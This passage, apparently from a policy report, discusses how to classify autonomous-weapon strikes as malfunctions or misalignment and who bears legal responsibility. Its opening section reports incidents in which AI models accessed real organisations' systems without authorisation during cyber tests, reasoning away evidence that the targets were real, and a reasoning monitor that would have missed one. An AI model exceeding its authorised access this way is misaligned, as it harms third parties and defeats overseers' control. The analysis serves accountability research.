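A case from outside warfare shows how hard it can be to choose between the labels. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

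In July the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as simulated. By September it called the behaviour misaligned. It had found that the models repeatedly reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real, and pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise.

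Anthropic changed its mind after more thorough work, in which its researchers also re-ran the models from points in the original records with edited evidence. One model barely changed its actions when they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

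The first of the seven questions answered "yes" is number 4, because nobody had authorised or tested these exercises on the real internet. This matches the July account. The re-runs also support a "yes" to number 6. Both answers are useful because Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but also that its models should behave appropriately when isolation fails. If Anthropic had stopped at the configuration error, it would have fixed the connection but not the recklessness.

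According to the assessment, one type of automatic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. A weapon's explanation of a strike would be similarly weak evidence unless investigators could test it against the recordings. The company assessed its own product, and it has arranged for METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate the same incidents.

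### Vague orders and changed intentions

The hunter can't misread an order, because it gets only a square, a time and a fixed target type. A more advanced weapon might turn ordinary language into missions. Suppose a commander tells such a weapon to "make the square safe for our aircraft by ten o'clock", and it destroys a power line that supplies both an enemy radar and a village clinic. The commander is appalled, but the order didn't rule out cutting the clinic's power. The instructions in the four Anthropic incidents had a similar gap, since none stated which systems were part of the exercise.

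One way to decide is to ask what competent officers would have understood the order to mean. If nearly all of them would have ruled out the power line, the weapon departed from the intended objective. If they disagree, the order was defective and there was no settled intention for the weapon to depart from. It would be better to ask a few officers before the launch, because people who know about the clinic will find it hard to say honestly what they would have assumed.

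Intentions can also change after activation. Suppose the commander launches the hunter at six, the two sides agree a ceasefire at seven, and the hunter destroys a launcher at half past seven. The strike matched what the commander intended at launch but not at impact. The American definition of an unintended engagement depends on what commanders or operators "did not intend", but does not specify at what time.

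The fairest standard for judging the weapon seems to be the last intention anyone could have communicated to it. If a cancel signal reached the hunter but a faulty circuit failed to process it, that was a malfunction. If the signal was processed but training had led the software to finish a dive regardless, that was a learned departure from the intention. If jamming blocked the signal, the hunter followed its last instructions, and calling it misaligned would be unreasonable. A court may still find fault with the launch. If the commander knew at six that ceasefire talks were nearly complete, a ceasefire was foreseeable, and a one-hour search would have been safer than a two-hour one.

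### Refusing a lawful order, obeying an unlawful one

Suppose a version of the hunter finds an enemy launcher in an empty field and does not dive. If it has a rule to abort whenever it detects a person, and it mistook a scarecrow for one, this is an ordinary false alarm. But the cause could also be the reward. If engineers set the penalty for hitting a civilian vehicle at 10,000 points instead of 190, the software would dive in the last minute only if its confidence exceeded 99.9%, which might never happen. This specification error, which makes the weapon too cautious, counts as a failure under the American definition but not as an unintended engagement, because the weapon used no force. The same error in a ship's defensive gun could still get the crew killed.

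In the opposite case, a weapon does exactly what a commander wants, but the commander wants something illegal. If the commander marks a clinic as the target and the weapon destroys it, the weapon is perfectly aligned with its user, and the strike is an intended but unlawful use. Closer alignment with the commander would only make such crimes easier to carry out.

One might therefore want weapons to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must when an order is manifestly illegal. But the ICRC holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, which is a reason not to rely on weapons to refuse. An enemy could also exploit a weapon that refused too readily, for example by illegally painting medical symbols on its launchers.

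A narrower solution is a fixed list of protected places that the weapon will not attack, whoever gives the order. The weapon needs no legal reasoning to follow the list, but the list won't include a clinic that opened last week. The list also changes how investigators should classify a strike. If a commander orders an attack on a listed clinic and the weapon carries it out, the commander intended the crime and the weapon malfunctioned, even though it did what its user wanted.

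## Who is responsible when a strike is called a malfunction?

Suppose the air-defence hunter destroys an excavator, the driver dies, and a spokesperson calls the strike a malfunction. If that explanation holds, a prosecutor probably has nobody to charge and the government can argue that it broke no law. The driver's family may get nothing, or only what the government chooses to pay. The rules on attacks contain no exception for malfunctions, so the explanation helps only if it shows that people lacked intent or could not have foreseen the strike.

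### State responsibility and war crimes

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. Conduct in war is usually easy to attribute, because soldiers act for the state even when they disobey instructions. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

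A weapon's autonomy doesn't break this link. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, traces responsibility to the commander's decision to use the weapon, which is the state's conduct whatever the software does next. But somebody must first find fault with the commander, which Pacholska thinks could be unfair if a complex weapon passed its review, operated in conditions like those of its tests and malfunctioned anyway. For future weapons that can rewrite their own rules, Pacholska suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, which would make the state directly responsible for what it does, though no state has tried this.

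Crootof writes in *War torts* (2016) that prosecutors of war crimes must generally prove that the accused acted wilfully, meaning with intent or, for some violations, recklessly. A reckless commander knows about a serious risk to civilians and takes it without justification, whereas a negligent one overlooks a risk that a competent officer would have noticed. Boulanin and colleagues found that states disagree about whether recklessness or negligence can count as wilful.

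Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, excludes criminal responsibility for a mistake of fact only if the mistake negates the mental element of the crime (quoted in Pereverzeva, 2020, *Mistake of Fact in International Law*). If the crime requires intent, this can protect even a foolish commander. Someone who sincerely mistakes a building site for a launcher depot doesn't intend to attack civilians, even if the evidence was weak.

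Criminal law is therefore weakest where autonomous weapons are most likely to go wrong. Boulanin and colleagues think few users will program a weapon to attack civilians, but more will fail to take precautions, such as finding out what is in the area. The treaties on the law of war give no clear basis for treating that failure alone as a war crime.

Superiors and designers are also hard to convict. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that command responsibility depends on a subordinate committing a crime, which a machine can't do, though the doctrine can still apply when a human subordinate misuses the weapon. Designers often finish their work before the war begins and know nothing of the particular attack. Bo, a legal scholar, disputes that there will always be such gaps in responsibility, and has argued that reading "wilful" to include recklessness and negligence could raise standards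 of precaution.

An Iranian case shows how the two kinds of responsibility can diverge. In January 2020, an Iranian officer spotted an aircraft but could not tell whether it was civilian. The officer tried for less than a minute to get guidance from a command centre, then fired two missiles and killed all 176 people on Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, according to Just Security. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) argues that if this was a mistake, it was probably still a violation of the law of war but not a war crime. Iran had to do everything feasible to verify the target, and had to hold fire if there was substantial doubt, whether or not it intended to kill civilians.

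### Can an honest mistake breach the rule of distinction?

It is harder to say whether there is a breach if everyone took every feasible precaution and the weapon still hit civilians. Some argue that there is, because the duty concerns results. The treaties require armies to direct attacks only at military objectives, and mention wilfulness only when listing the gravest breaches. From this they conclude that intent is part of the crime but not of the basic rule.

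On the opposing view, "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can negate. Pacholska finds modest support for this in case law and state practice. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

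The commission's ruling is weaker support than it first seems, because the commission also treated indiscriminate attacks as unlawful, and an attack can be indiscriminate without any intention to hit civilians. Compensation is also inconclusive. States often pay victims of mistakes without admitting liability, as the United States did after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, but Pacholska notes that they do the same for obvious violations.

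Even if mistakes can excuse a state, lawyers have to decide which ones. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) distinguishes two possible rules for force used in self-defence, one that excuses any honest mistake and one that also requires the mistake to be reasonable. An honesty test alone would reward an army for knowing little about its weapons. The answer may also depend on the body of law, so a state excused under the law of war might still be responsible under human rights law. Marko Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah submitted a brief to the European Court of Human Rights about the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Part of it examines how a mistake of fact affects a state's duties under the right to life, according to the University of Nottingham's *HRLC intervenes in ECtHR Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*.

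This assumes that a person was mistaken about the target, but when an autonomous weapon fires, there may be no such person. Pacholska imagines villagers who flee towards an army base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and an automated gun system that identifies them as attackers. In one version, sentries look and agree that the villagers are attackers, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska thinks there was no breach if no further check was feasible. In the other version, the system fires by itself, and Pacholska finds a breach because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target.

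In the second version, no person held a false belief about the villagers. Similarly, the hunter's commander never mistook the excavator for a launcher and may not have known it was there. The commander could only have been wrong in more general beliefs, such as that the square was empty or that the classifier was sound. A court that accepts the mistake argument would have to ask whether those beliefs were reasonable, so the tests, the review and the maps would matter more than anything that happened in the last ten seconds.

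Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction in a weapon as *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. An overlooked design failure, however, could make the state responsible for a poor weapons review. Pacholska also warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error.

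States can't use this defence if their own conduct caused the situation or if they assumed the risk of it. A government that approved the hunter knowing that it mistakes 2% of excavators for launchers would struggle to call a strike on an excavator unforeseen, and has arguably assumed the risk. The defence fits much better when a steering fin snaps in flight for no discoverable reason.

The disagreement over results and intent partly reflects two uses of the law. Nasu (2025) distinguishes applying the law during operations, through training and supervision, from applying it in adjudication, and finds that the two follow different logic. A commander can't follow a rule against unforeseeable accidents, but a tribunal deciding who should bear a loss would more naturally choose the state that launched the weapon than the driver's family.

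### One cracked sensor, three legal answers

Suppose a joint in the hunter's heat sensor cracks, so the sensor reads a cold engine as warm. The munition destroys a parked excavator and kills a mechanic. In each of the following cases, the same part fails with the same results, but people knew different things beforehand.

In the first case, neither tests nor inspections had revealed any weakness, and the commander launched within the approved conditions. No one committed a crime. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, the state committed no breach either. If the duty concerns results, the state can still plead *force majeure*, and its case would be about as strong as any. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states and legal specialists hold that such "true accidents" don't necessarily make the state responsible.

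In the second case, technicians had found the crack in three of 60 munitions that came back unused, and headquarters kept launching. If that 5% is typical, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the next 40 munitions carries the fault (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The state is now presumptively responsible, because its agents foresaw the danger and ignored it. But a conviction may be difficult, because a criminal court needs one person with both the conduct and the guilty mind, whereas state responsibility can combine what different officials knew and did. The technicians knew about the crack but launched nothing, and the commander who launched the munition may never have seen their report. The best candidate for prosecution is whoever read the report and let the launches continue, provided the law covers recklessness.

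In the third case, the approval banned launches below freezing and the commander launched at −20 °C. The crack is a real malfunction, but the cold caused it, so the state contributed to the malfunction and cannot rely on *force majeure*. Disobeying the approval isn't automatically a breach of the rules on attacks, though it is good evidence that the commander neglected a feasible precaution. A conviction may depend on whether the approval explained the limit, because a commander who read only "not below 0 °C" may have thought that just the battery was at stake. One who read "the sensor may mistake parked vehicles for targets" knowingly took a risk with civilian lives.

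### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants states to pay even when nobody is at fault. She proposes adding "war torts" alongside war crimes, much as civil claims for injury exist alongside criminal law. Her 2016 article focused on autonomous weapons and defined war torts as serious violations of the law of war for which states are responsible. Under that definition, a victim's claim might still fail if an honest mistake isn't a violation. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) went further and proposed that states also pay for lawful acts that harm civilians, since nobody is currently liable for lawful but unintended harm.

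If armies had to pay for wrong strikes even when they were not at fault, they would have a reason to reduce errors that the law now tolerates. In the earlier farmland example, the hunters accepted ten civilian machines a week as targets with the original classifier and one with the better classifier, and each wrong strike killed two people. At a hypothetical $1 million per death, the better classifier would save the army $18 million a week in payments, but it may save nothing if the army pays only when it has acted unreasonably.

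One objection is that rich states could treat the payments as a price for killing civilians. Crootof answers that the scheme would complement criminal law, so a commander who deliberately attacked civilians could still go to prison. The objection is stronger for reckless attacks in countries that criminalise only intentional ones.

A second objection is that armies might go back to artillery, and kill more people, if the scheme made them pay for every civilian killed by an autonomous weapon but not for those killed lawfully by artillery. This is a good argument against a scheme limited to autonomous weapons. The 2022 version largely avoids the problem by covering other weapons too, but that makes it more expensive and gives states, which would have to consent, more reason to refuse. Türkiye, for one, doesn't want the Geneva talks to lead to a binding treaty even on autonomous weapons alone,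 according to a United Nations transcript.

Victims would still have to prove whose weapon hit them. A state that has to pay for malfunctions as well as unlawful attacks gains less by calling an attack a malfunction, but more by denying that it fired.

### How to test a claim of malfunction

Governments already have reasons to misdescribe attacks. In December 2024 Russian forces shot down an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft carrying 67 people, and it crashed in Kazakhstan. *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (Mutalov, 2026) reports that Russia at first denied the attack and that its air transport agency blamed a bird strike. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. Officials called it a "tragic accident", though Pacholska cites the military's own investigation as an example of how failing to take precautions breaks the law. *"Mistakes"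 in War* (2024) proposes legal responsibility for recklessness in such cases.

An autonomous weapon could make the excuse of a malfunction more convincing. Suppose a commander wants to wreck a civilian building site with 50 excavators, and a weapon searching for launchers has a 64% chance of attacking one of them as it passes over. The commander orders a search for launchers over the site. Afterwards the logs show an ordinary classification error, consistent with the expected error rate. Only evidence of what the commander knew and wanted would reveal the crime.

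Investigators therefore need several kinds of record.

| Record | Supports the claim of malfunction | Undermines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders and planning messages | The commander had good reason to expect launchers and no civilians | The commander knew about the building site and had no reports of launchers |
| Review conditions | The launch met all of them | The unit launched over snow |
| Software version | It matches the version the reviewer approved | The unit had installed a retrained classifier that nobody had reviewed |
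| Test and maintenance records | They show no earlier sign of the fault | Technicians had reported the same fault |
| Weapon and operator logs | The sensor read a cold engine as warm | The sensor worked, or an operator recognised the excavator and let the dive continue |

Boulanin and colleagues suggest an electronic trail of decisions and an on-board black box that records sensor input, communications and decisions. A black box in a munition has to survive the explosion, or the munition has to transmit its data before impact. If the enemy jams the link, the data from the most useful seconds may be lost.

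The army also controls most of these records and could alter them. A partial remedy is to compute a short digital fingerprint of the software and orders before each launch and deposit it with an outside body. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the contents, but any later change to a file would produce a different fingerprint. A matching fingerprint can't show that the original order was honest.

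### Investigation and logs in the Geneva text

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states, parties to conflicts and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States "must" ensure individual accountability and take steps to prevent and suppress violations. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to take appropriate action.

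If the duty to investigate covers only incidents that already look like violations, a government could call a strike a malfunction and skip the investigation needed to check that claim. The words "may involve" should prevent this, since a wrecked civilian vehicle is usually reason enough to investigate whether there was a violation.

According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that the duties to suppress violations and ensure effective investigation are customary law and not purely an internal matter for each state. Mozambique preferred to let each state decide how to implement its mechanisms.

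Utrecht University and APILS proposed adding a request for operational logs to the paragraph on investigations. The logs would have to be detailed enough for states to recount and review how the weapons functioned, so recording only the time of impact would not be enough. The proposal set no retention period and gave outsiders no right to see the logs. It also covered only how the weapon functioned, so an army could comply without keeping the commander's messages.

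The next day, however, the chair said that his revised draft cut the paragraph on investigations to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. He said he had also adjusted that paragraph and the one on suppressing violations to reflect states' differing obligations. His summary of the changes did not mention logs.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the final report, adopted the previous week on 4 September, includes measures on responsibility and accountability. He did not specify there what states must investigate or which records they should keep. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, a government could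 announce that its classifier had malfunctioned and refuse to let anyone else examine it.
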